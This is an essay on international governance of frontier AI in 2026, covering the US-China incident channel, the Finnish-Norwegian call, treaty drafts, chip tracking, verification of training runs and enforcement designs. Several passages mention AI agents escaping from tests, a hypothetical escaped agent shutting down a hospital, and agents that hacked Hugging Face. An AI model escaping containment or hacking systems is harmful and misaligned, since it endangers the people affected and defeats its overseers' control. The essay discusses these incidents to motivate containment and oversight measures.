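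China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials said its purposes were joint innovation, help for developing countries and better alignment of national rules and technical standards. As proposed, it would have no inspectors or penalties. Access to models and training could persuade many poorer states to join, much as the promise of nuclear technology drew states to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But this help would encourage members to develop AI carefully only if they had to do so to receive it.

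### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Washington in late September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also planned a separate dialogue on AI for November, CBS News reports in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House named it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

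Before the US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for raising the alarm (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). On 17 November the talks were still due, and nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced since then that the talks have taken place.

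After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. An oral agreement that doesn't define "major" or "involved" would be extremely hard to verify, and this one doesn't concern how companies train models.

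The incident channel has better prospects because both sides have a selfish reason to use it. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a Chinese hospital. If Beijing mistakes this for a deliberate attack, it may retaliate, so Washington gains from explaining quickly. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason. The gain from staying silent is often small, so the channel might work without any penalty for silence.

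A US-China AI incident channel would still need reporting rules and procedures that don't exist. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff. If a developer notices an AI escape in time in 80 per cent of cases, tells its government promptly in 60 per cent of those, and the government passes the warning on half the time, the other country hears about 24 per cent of escapes. A strict domestic reporting law that raised the 60 per cent to 90 would increase that share to 36 per cent. The three-month delay before Australia's government learned of OpenAI's Medicare breach suggests that detection and reporting by developers are weak even between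 friendly countries.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the US-China relationship can currently support. China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, while Trump told reporters that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more, roughly twice the Institute for Progress's estimate of 6.5 months. Four days before Bessent described the military understanding, the Commerce Department moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips it rents in other countries.

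### The call of 21 September

Finland and Norway want UN members to explore an institution that would do more than any of these bodies. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), says it should be "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The statement also asks companies to adopt open safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment, and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise.

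Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The text of the call describes a weaker body. The agency carries out verification itself, whereas the proposed institution would "enable" verification, which could mean no more than publishing methods for others to use. The call doesn't mention penalties, or rewards for members that comply. States would only "explore" creating the institution, so a signatory could keep its promise by discussing the idea.

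Convening states when a model crosses a capability threshold is the most original part of the proposal. Most treaties fix their rules in advance, but nobody knows which abilities the models of 2028 will have, so it may be sensible to agree now on what should trigger a meeting and decide later what to do. Finding out that a model has crossed the threshold would be difficult. Its developer might discover this months before release, or never, and would have to tell someone. The institution would need either inspectors or compulsory notice of the kind the EU already requires when a training run passes its compute threshold. Once they met, the states would also have to agree on a response. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board found Iran in breach in June 2025 but took until September 2026 to refer it to the Security Council, and a frontier developer can release several new models in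 that time.

At its launch, the call had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. One more country had joined by the next day, when *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as missing. The call remained open for others to endorse. On 28 October, leaders from 31 countries attended an online follow-up meeting, but attending did not count as signing the call. They left it to experts to discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*.

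None of the 20 original countries hosts a leading frontier developer, but they aren't powerless. The European Commission can already fine those developers, and the Netherlands controls exports of ASML's chipmaking machines. The signatories could affect companies outside their borders by making access to their markets or equipment depend on testing. The call doesn't propose this, perhaps because several signatories would not have signed if it did.

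### The Security Council

Two days after the launch, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the presidency, argued that AI makes it easier to gain expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons, which would bring the subject within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

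The American representative, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation describes China's ambassador as taking the opposite position in reply. But China risks little by supporting international governance while the United States is blocking it, and it had not signed the Finnish and Norwegian call either. Accepting foreign inspectors in its data centres would be much better evidence of its intentions.

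Trump's explanation is that other countries want to stop American progress because the United States is ahead. This is partly plausible, since a general slowdown would give China time to catch up. But a country that is behind also suffers if the one ahead loses control of a dangerous system, and in Roussel and colleagues' model both states prefer to pause once they think the catastrophe would be bad enough. It isn't clear from the speeches how bad either government thinks it would be.

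Even if both governments changed their minds, the Security Council would be a poor place to enforce an AI agreement. Unlike the AI bodies, it can impose binding sanctions, but the United States and China, the two states that matter most, could veto any sanctions against themselves.

### Proposals with more force

Ho and colleagues' 2023 paper describes four possible international institutions for AI. A Commission on Frontier AI would build agreement among experts, as the UN's scientific panel now tries to do. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers large amounts of compute and access to companies' models.

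Of these bodies, only the Governance Organisation could verify anything, and only the Collaborative could offer a reward. Separating the two jobs would avoid a conflict that has troubled the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both promotes and polices nuclear technology. But it would make the reward a weaker incentive to comply, unless the Collaborative refused to share its models with countries that fail the Governance Organisation's checks. Ho and colleagues recognise that spreading powerful models could be dangerous.

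On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a narrower body. CNA reports that it would set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious incidents, which should eventually become public. Under the proposal, such models would at first be air-gapped, or physically cut off from outside networks.

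This proposal fits the accidents of 2026 better than the September call. The call asks for testing before deployment, but the agents that hacked Hugging Face escaped during a test. An air gap is also easier to inspect than a model's intentions, because an inspector can look for a network connection. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. His argument is a reason to doubt predictions of extinction, but it is a weak objection to this proposal because containment standards are meant to prevent engineering failures.

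The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone if companies built it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty to be led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and monitor runs above 10²². Clusters with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips would have to be in monitored facilities. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

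The chip limit is low because of the training limit. Sixteen chips that each perform 400 trillion calculations a second would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ calculations, so someone hiding a cluster just below the limit couldn't quickly train a forbidden model. A thousand hidden chips could do it in about a month. These limits become less effective as developers get more from each calculation. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third every year, then in a little over two years a run of 10²⁴ calculations would achieve what takes 10²⁵ today. The draft therefore also restricts research, which is far harder to monitor than a building full of chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that new methods could undermine the agreement and that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

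The draft brings states in by stages and lets penalties escalate, with force as a last resort. Starting with the two leading powers makes sense, because an agreement without them would leave out most frontier training. Once both had joined, they could make it very hard for other states to stay out, as the first members of the Montreal Protocol did.

Escalation can also make a threat more believable. Suppose inspectors detect 60 per cent of breaches. If the only available penalty is 1,000 but members impose it just 10 per cent of the time, a cheater's expected loss is 0.6 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 60. If members start with a penalty of 200 and impose it 80 per cent of the time, the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.8 × 200 = 96. The smaller penalty deters more, and members can still threaten to go further if the breach continues.

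But the ladder works much better against a middle-sized state than against the treaty's two leaders. If the United States cheated, only China could impose a severe penalty, and vice versa. The upper steps would then mean a confrontation between nuclear powers. Supporters of the draft reply that uncontrolled superintelligence would be worse. Only governments that share this belief would have much reason to sign, and they may comply with little threat of punishment.

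### Leaving an AI treaty

A treaty's exit clause matters more for AI than for most subjects, because a state that leaves could catch up fast. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. A data centre like Huawei's at Horinger, with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, could perform 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, in about 36 days at the same rate of 400 trillion per second per chip. With the same notice period, a state could give notice, start training the next day and finish the run before its withdrawal took effect, unless the inspectors stayed and could keep the chips locked.

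When North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it kept the plutonium it had separated as a member. A state leaving an AI agreement would similarly keep any chips and models it had received as rewards, along with whatever its engineers had learned. Negotiators could require a departing state to return the hardware or keep it under inspection, and could agree in advance on trade restrictions that start automatically. A similar automatic mechanism in the 2015 Iran deal brought back UN sanctions, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

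Making it too hard to leave would discourage states from joining, particularly when nobody knows what AI will look like in five years. The right to leave also protects members that keep their promises from being bound by a treaty that others are breaking. If China secretly resumed training, the American threat to leave and resume training too might be the strongest penalty available, just as trading partners punish a cheat by restoring their own tariffs. But the same right also lets a state leave because it has found a faster way to win.

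Whether a member has a good reason to leave a treaty depends on the treaty's purpose. If the purpose is to prevent accidents, a member could reasonably want to leave once containment works well, but if it is to preserve a balance of power, the same member would have to stay. A pause "until it is safe" also requires someone to decide when that is, and a country that is behind has reason to say "not yet" for longer than one that is ahead. Members can avoid settling this at the start by agreeing to a fixed term and renewing it after reviewing the evidence. A fixed term also gives every member a date on which it can leave without embarrassment and for which it can prepare.

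### The case against a strong body

Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Part of this opposition is a wish to avoid outside control, but critics without that motive also worry about concentrated power. A body that could enter any large data centre and stop any training run would know some of the world's most valuable secrets. If it also ran the only project allowed to build the most advanced models, there might be nobody able to check whoever controlled it. No founding document can guarantee that the body's officials will stay honest or that a powerful member won't take it over.

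Designers can reduce the danger by keeping inspection separate from development and by letting states carry out the penalties. The OPCW's inspectors, for example, have no chemical weapons programme of their own. Without joint development, one company or government may still win the race and gain the same power, with no other members to restrain it. Still, a failed inspectorate would be much less harmful than a captured world laboratory, which is a good reason to be more cautious about joint development than about inspection.

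Capture can also happen less visibly, through benchmarks and membership. China's state-backed Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads the push to turn the ITU's benchmark into a testing system, and whoever writes a benchmark influences which models count as safe. At the AI for Good summit in July 2026, the ITU launched a commission of more than 40 members, including executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft but nobody from civil society or universities, according to Stokel-Walker. The commission has no regulatory powers, so this may do little harm, but a body that sets binding limits would attract far more lobbying. A body that excluded companies would struggle to understand the models. Publishing test methods and letting rival experts repeat the tests would probably do more to limit capture than balancing the membership.

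The most common complaint is slowness. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, said in Geneva that agreement among 193 states is almost impossible and that those states could never create the UN today. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, thinks talks on a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on undisturbed. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

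Spielkamp is right that governments can prosecute a break-in without a treaty, but hacking laws usually require intent, which may be hard to prove when an agent escapes from a test. They also don't cover a dangerous model that hasn't broken into anything, and national enforcement doesn't restrain developers in other countries. Governments can enforce their own laws while negotiating a treaty, and the talks needn't include 193 states. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators started with the main producers and later tightened the limits without new ratifications. Experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice in under a year.

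The objection that rivals will stay out is harder to answer. An agreement that restrains only careful countries could let careless ones take the lead. A treaty could address this by having its limits take effect only when countries with enough of the world's compute have joined, as the Montreal Protocol did with consumption of CFCs. No member would then have to slow down alone. But such a clause effectively lets each of the largest powers veto the treaty's start, and the United States, which has most of the compute, has already said that it won't slow down.

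### Several smaller bodies

Some people who want more governance would still rather not have one central organisation. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compared centralised and fragmented governance using the history of other international regimes. A central body has more political power and saves governments the cost of attending many meetings. It also leaves less room for forum shopping, the practice of taking an issue to whichever organisation will give the most convenient answer. But it may be slow and brittle, and it often has to weaken its rules to attract members. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central institution that states can't easily replace could be worse than fragmentation.

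AI governance is fragmented, and the leading governments are already choosing their forums. The United States prefers bilateral talks and voluntary agreements with companies, China is very active at the ITU, and the Finnish and Norwegian group wants a new institution linked to the UN. Britain, which was missing from the September list, signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026) in November, which covers international governance among other subjects. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20. The Paris call has another list of members.

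Overlapping bodies can be useful if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three bodies each have a 50 per cent chance of missing a dangerous model. If their failures are independent, all three will miss it only one time in eight. But if all three rely on the same voluntary reports from developers, one missing report can cause them all to miss the model, and the chance of that stays close to one in two. The UN panel, the network of institutes and the signatories in Paris all now depend heavily on what companies choose to share, so having several bodies gives less protection than it appears to.

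These bodies could be more useful if they divided the work between them. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thinks the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them, and let national governments handle whatever they can. The institutes could then develop the tests, and the US-China channel could handle the most urgent warnings. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, expects binding global rules to remain out of reach in the current political climate. He thinks that leaves national rules that companies apply worldwide and the companies' own policies.

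## Which design features carry over to AI

Binding global rules may not be achievable today, but a serious accident could change that quickly, and negotiators in a hurry would probably copy existing designs. The table compares the main ones.

| Case | How others find breaches | Sanction | Reward | Non-parties | Who punishes | How rules change | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledges | Companies' own reports, a few resident evaluators | None | None | Unaffected | Nobody | Each company revises its own | More safety documents |
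| EU AI Act | Reports, information requests, model evaluations | Fines, recall | Milder treatment for Code signatories | Covers foreign firms that sell in the EU | European Commission | New legislation; experts write the Code | Too early to measure |
| US chip controls | Customs checks, prosecutions | Loss of chips | Licences for some chips | The target never agreed to anything | US government | Government decision | Probably a delay of months |
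| Nuclear | Accounts, inspections, intelligence | UN and national sanctions | Civil nuclear technology | Limits on nuclear exports | Security Council, single states | Optional protocol | Members much less likely to seek the bomb |
| Chemical | Declarations, inspections | Loss of voting rights | Help with peaceful chemistry | Limits on listed chemicals | Members, Security Council | Members can amend the lists | All declared stockpiles destroyed |
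| Biological | Unchecked reports, defectors | None of its own | No conditional reward | No special limits | Security Council, in theory | Consensus | No good estimate |
| Ozone | Reported data, air monitoring | Trade limits | Payments from a fund | Trade ban | Members | Two-thirds vote can tighten limits | Over 98 per cent of the chemicals phased out |
| Money laundering | Evaluations by other countries | Public listing | Removal from the list | Listed like anyone else | Banks and investors | Members revise the standards | Many new laws, more detection, no proof of less laundering |

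Where an older regime clearly changed what countries did, the enforcers usually had their own reasons to punish. Banks close accounts in listed countries to protect their profits, the United States threatened its allies because it didn't want them to have nuclear weapons, and members of the ozone treaty didn't want their factories to move abroad. Where punishment depended on the Security Council, a single permanent member could veto it.

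### Following chips from the factory

Nuclear inspectors can account for the material needed to make a bomb because it is scarce and only a few kinds of plant can make it. Chips are the equivalent for frontier AI. TSMC makes almost all the advanced logic dies, three companies make the fast memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the densest dies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that this concentration makes it feasible to monitor every new chip.

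Officials would record a unique number for each chip at the factory, then track it through testing and packaging to a data centre on an international register. Governments would refuse transfers to anywhere else. Inspectors would count the chips at the data centre and install cameras to make sure they stay there. Between visits, the owner could show roughly where a chip is by letting servers at known locations send it a coded challenge and time the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip is nearby. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of these servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

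*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tracking chips is more promising than searching for secret data centres. The chip supply chain is narrow, and any single data centre matters less as developers get better at training one model across several sites.

Public information already identifies the owners of most frontier chips, but the locations of only a few. Koopmanschap and Barten report that of 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide, researchers could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them, but had identified the facilities housing only 15 per cent. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. The data come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* and a related survey of data centres. Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents, so the figures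 probably measure computing capacity rather than the number of physical chips.

The 15 per cent is less of a problem than it sounds, because the survey covered only large sites and relied on permits, company documents and satellite images, whereas a government can order companies to declare their chips. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so honest declarations from those five would cover most of it.

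The number of sites also looks manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power 10,000 H100s need. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects more than 1,400 nuclear facilities. The data centre estimate dates from 2023 and was probably too low even then, but an AI inspectorate could start at about the size of the nuclear one.

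### Checking a declared training run

Knowing where the chips are doesn't tell an inspector what they are doing. The chemical weapons inspectors solved a similar problem by asking narrow questions that a company could answer without giving away its secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a way to do this for computing:

1. During training, the hardware produces a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, for each piece of data and software it uses. The code identifies the data without revealing them, and the developer can't swap in different data later without changing the code.
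2. The developer later brings the real data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes.
3. The same computers run checks on the data, such as repeating parts of the training to see whether they get the same result, or testing the finished model for dangerous abilities.
4. Only the verdict leaves the building.

The codes could come from security features already built into the newest chips, or from separate devices on the network that connects the chips. Inspectors also need to know that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. Suppose they check 90 days of work at a data centre with 10,000 chips, a total of 900,000 chip-days. If they can confirm what happened in 820,000 of those, 80,000 remain unverified. At 400 trillion calculations a second per chip, a run of 10²⁵ calculations takes about 289,000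 chip-days, which is too many to hide in that gap. But a run of 10²⁴, the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, takes about 29,000, so the gap could hide two. A stricter limit therefore needs much more exact accounts. The same is true of plutonium, where a small measurement error at a large plant can hide enough material for several bombs.

Parts of AI verification already work. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes how the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran code that all three could inspect on data that each kept private. Harack thinks the technology is good enough for commercial models but wouldn't rely on it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. The technology's makers designed it for cloud customers, who face much weaker attackers.

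Most of the equipment needed to check compliance with a treaty between great powers doesn't exist yet. Harack and colleagues estimate that states can already check an agreement to pool resources in a joint project. States can't yet check rules about what happens inside data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. The estimate is deliberately cautious, since it assumes that algorithms improve fast and that developers can spread training over many small sites at little cost. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would still be very hard to check after five years, because the devices move around and armies won't let rivals examine them.

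Ansari is less optimistic because, of the 20 hardware mechanisms he assessed for readiness, the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. Meters built into chips, for example, might take up to four years to develop and another four to spread widely enough. Separate devices would be faster because technicians can add some of them to existing chips, and Harack and colleagues think a focused effort might produce them in months. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that cheats could get around both kinds until much more research is done.

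Each side will also suspect the other of building a back door into the devices. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each bloc could build its own security processor and that a chip's output would have to pass through both. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one tampered device if there were 1,000 of them, and an over 99 per cent chance if there were 5,000.

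Until the equipment is ready, giving inspectors physical access can often make up for it, as Scher and Thiergart emphasise. This is politically difficult because states would have to accept the most intrusive checks at the start, when they trust each other least.

### Which check fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: ensuring that monitored chips aren't used to break the rules, ensuring that new chips enter the monitored system, and finding chips that are already outside it. For each task they look for a breaking point, the amount of compute below which a measure stops working. These breaking points matter because developers need less and less compute to reach the same level of ability, so an agreement has to cover ever smaller groups of chips.

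Monitoring known chips gets more expensive as the limit falls, but it still works, and inspectors can always shut down a site if they're unsure. Tracking new chips should also work as long as only a few factories can make them. Finding hidden capacity fails first. Sites with about 10,000 or more H100s are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect, and a determined state might be able to hide a larger one. The 10,000 figure depends heavily on one open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

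The limit could start to matter soon, because 10,000 chips can already reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk in about a month. If the compute needed for the same ability fell by two-thirds each year, about 1,100 chips would be enough after two years. An agreement that depended on spotting hidden sites might then stop working in its third year.

Registering existing chips early would be much safer. Once every new chip is registered, a hidden stock can't grow, and its chips slowly wear out. A willing government can also find chips that foreigners can't. For example, chips smuggled into China are hidden from the US government but not necessarily from the Chinese government, which could declare most of them if it wanted an agreement to work.

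People can also reveal what satellites miss. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three of which rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. These three need no new technology. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme when nobody had the right to inspect it. If each person on a secret project had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 87 per cent with 200 people but only 18 per cent with 20. As AI takes over more of AI development, secret projects will need fewer staff, so this kind of detection will probably get weaker too.

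### Access as a penalty and a reward

The nuclear treaty attracted members by offering technology they wanted and couldn't easily get elsewhere. AI meets that condition for most countries, but some forms of access are much safer to offer than others.

A country that receives chips can keep them if it later breaks the rules or leaves. Engineers have proposed chips that slow down or stop unless an authority keeps renewing their licence. Ansari thinks this needs more research and has little political chance, since few governments would let foreigners switch off their computers. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone disables a chip would weaken the objection, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

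Cloud services are easier to withdraw than hardware because a provider can suspend an account at once, and a country that leaves the agreement loses the service instead of keeping the chips. Most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, so cloud companies could enforce rules against many of them. They couldn't do this to developers that own their data centres, such as Google and Meta, and a customer might find another provider in a country with looser rules.

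Models work in a similar way. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can end access within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but it can't get the weights back once it hands them over. An AI body that wanted to reward its members should therefore offer computing time and access to models before it offers chips or weights. Some countries will see this as dependence on American companies and would rather have their own hardware, even if it's worse.

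None of this is likely to influence China much. It has been turning down some of the American chips it could buy, and its developers have strong models of their own. Ansari also cites a game-theory model in which very strict export controls backfire because they speed up the rival's innovation. Access gives much more leverage over the many countries that will never build a frontier model but could host somebody else's data centre.

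The ozone fund relied on a different condition. It paid the cost of complying, and countries couldn't turn that money into CFCs as directly as they could turn chips into a dangerous model. An AI body could also meet this condition if its rich members paid for regulators, inspectors and secure data centres in poorer ones.

### Certifying countries

Restricting market access worked for ozone, and Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a way to do the same for AI. An International AI Organization would certify countries, and national regulators would deal with companies. To be certified, a country would have to adopt the agreed rules and show that it can enforce them. The rules might require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations and for data centres with more than 1,000 chips. Certified countries would refuse to import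 AI products from uncertified ones and could also refuse to sell them chips. In the strictest version, a country would have to apply these trade limits to keep its certificate.

Suppose a country sells $20 billion of AI products abroad each year and would spend $2 billion a year on meeting the standards. If certified countries make up 70 per cent of its market, staying out costs it $14 billion in sales. Joining costs $8 billion, made up of the $2 billion for compliance and $6 billion in lost sales to uncertified countries, so it joins. If certified countries make up only 40 per cent of its market, staying out costs $8 billion and joining costs $14 billion, so it stays out. Joining becomes the better choice once certified countries make up more than 55 per cent of its market. If certified countries also control the supply of advanced chips, and access to these is worth $5 billion a year to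 the country, that threshold drops to 42.5 per cent.

The example leaves out what a government thinks it could gain by having no rules. A country that expects unregulated AI to bring it $100 billion won't join for the sake of a $20 billion market.

This design has a big advantage over the nuclear one, because nobody has to vote for a penalty. The trade limits are already in each member's law, so they apply to an outsider unless a government acts to lift them. The limits are also probably legal. Trager and colleagues point out that world trade rules allow restrictions for safety and essential security interests, as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily.

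The trade limits would be hard to apply to goods made with AI. Trager and colleagues want them to cover products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. But a customs officer can't tell by looking at a car whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design it. The ozone negotiators gave up on a similar rule for products made with CFCs. Limits on models and AI services alone would be easier to enforce but would cost outsiders much less.

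A certificate could also reward countries for paperwork rather than effective regulation. Countries under pressure from the Financial Action Task Force passed the required laws much faster than they learned to use them. An AI body would have to test whether a regulator actually stops unsafe models, which takes skilled staff and access to the models. Trager and colleagues suggest that the international body could monitor companies for small countries that can't afford such a regulator. This would improve on the money-laundering system, in which a small country is expected to build nearly the same institutions as a large one.

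Trager and colleagues cite aviation as a precedent. There were 41 civil aviation accidents worldwide in 1944, when governments founded aviation's international body, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Much of that improvement must be due to better aircraft, so it's weak evidence for the certificates. The comparison is stronger on access to foreign markets, since airlines need foreign airports and AI companies need foreign customers. But a developer that uses its best model only for its own research doesn't need foreign customers for that model.

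The arrangement is most vulnerable to a large market leaving. Trager and colleagues accept that if a key state left, other members could drop the trade limits or leave too. The United States might also refuse to join, and members would then need considerable courage to declare it uncertified, because their own companies rely on American models and cloud services.

### Where AI differs from the older cases

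Private companies build most frontier AI, unlike the first nuclear weapons, which states built. Existing governance designs handle this difference fairly well. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit private plants, and the European Commission can fine AI developers directly. The main gaps are staff and political will.

No known design deals with model weights once people have copied them. Chemical weapons inspectors could watch a shell being destroyed and cross it off a list, but watching a developer delete a model doesn't show whether copies exist elsewhere. Rules therefore have to take effect before the weights get out. Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to keep the weights inside a data centre, and close monitoring of that data centre. This could work for closed models but not for open ones that are already public.

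AI also changes faster than states revise treaties. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an informal group that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use technology, decides by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates to its control lists. The ozone treaty's two-thirds vote is better than consensus, but its six-month delay is still long for AI. Aarne and Petrie propose rules that expire after a limited time, with an agreed baseline to fall back on. If the baseline is strict, a member that blocks an update is left with a stricter rule instead of an outdated one. That gives everyone a reason to keep negotiating, but makes governments more reluctant to sign.

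A short lead may be worth far more in AI than in most other fields. Better monitoring helps by exposing cheating sooner. Under START I, a treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, each country kept inspectors at certain sites in the other around the clock to check every vehicle and container large enough to hold a banned item. Inspectors in the largest data centres could similarly notice a breach within days. This is enough if the other side can catch up by restarting its own training. If governments believe that a lead of a few weeks is decisive, no existing design can reassure them. Sharing the gains through a joint project would remove the reason to race, but it would concentrate power in that project.

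The hardest difference to design around is that two states dominate AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves board seats for the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues suggest the same for AI. Reserved seats could persuade the United States and China to join, but would also make it easier for them to block penalties. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have some leverage in theory because they supply essential parts of the chip industry. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on American protection, so they are very unlikely to withhold chips from the United States if an AI inspector finds a breach.

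That leaves the arms control model, in which each of the two powers responds to the other's violations by dropping its own limits. It doesn't require an outside enforcer or a vote, and it kept the nuclear treaties going through many disputes, but it's fragile. Russia stopped inspections under the New START treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but neither could check. A dispute over Taiwan could end AI inspections in the same way.

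### Ranking the features

The ranking runs from the feature most likely to work for AI to the least likely.

| | Feature | Condition that made it work elsewhere | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| | **Likely to transfer** | | |
| 1 | Tracking a key input from the factory | A scarce material from few plants | Yes, while few companies can make advanced chips |
| 2 | Inspecting declared private sites | Narrow questions that protect secrets | Yes for limits on compute, less so for judging whether a model is dangerous |
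| 3 | An expert code attached to a binding duty | A regulator with power over the companies | Yes in the EU |
| 4 | Paying for compliance in poorer countries | Modest costs and willing donors | Probably, since regulators cost far less than data centres |
| | **Transferable under conditions** | | |
| 5 | Access to technology as a reward | Members can't get it elsewhere or misuse it | Only if suppliers can withdraw it, as with cloud services |
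| 6 | Trade limits on outsiders | Members make up most of the market | Only if the largest markets join and the limits cover traceable products |
| 7 | Confidential checks of declared activity | Equipment that both sides trust | Only after several years of development |
| 8 | Tightening rules by majority vote | Members accept being outvoted | Only if the United States and China do |
| 9 | Mutual suspension between two powers | Each can respond before the other gains much | Only if early detection works and a short lead isn't decisive |
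| | **Unlikely to transfer** | | |
| 10 | Public listing that scares off banks and investors | The target needs foreign money more than investors need the target | No for the United States, and doubtful for China |
| 11 | Searching for undeclared sites | Violations need large, distinctive facilities | Less and less, as developers need less compute |
| 12 | Verified destruction | Inspectors can count every item | No, because anyone can copy weights |
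| 13 | Penalties from the Security Council | No permanent member protects the violator | No, because both leading AI powers have a veto |

The ranking of trade limits is the most debatable. If the United States joined, they would belong near the top, because few countries could afford to lose American and European customers at once. Without the United States, trade limits could still keep smaller countries from becoming havens for careless developers, but they would have little effect on the companies that now train most frontier models.
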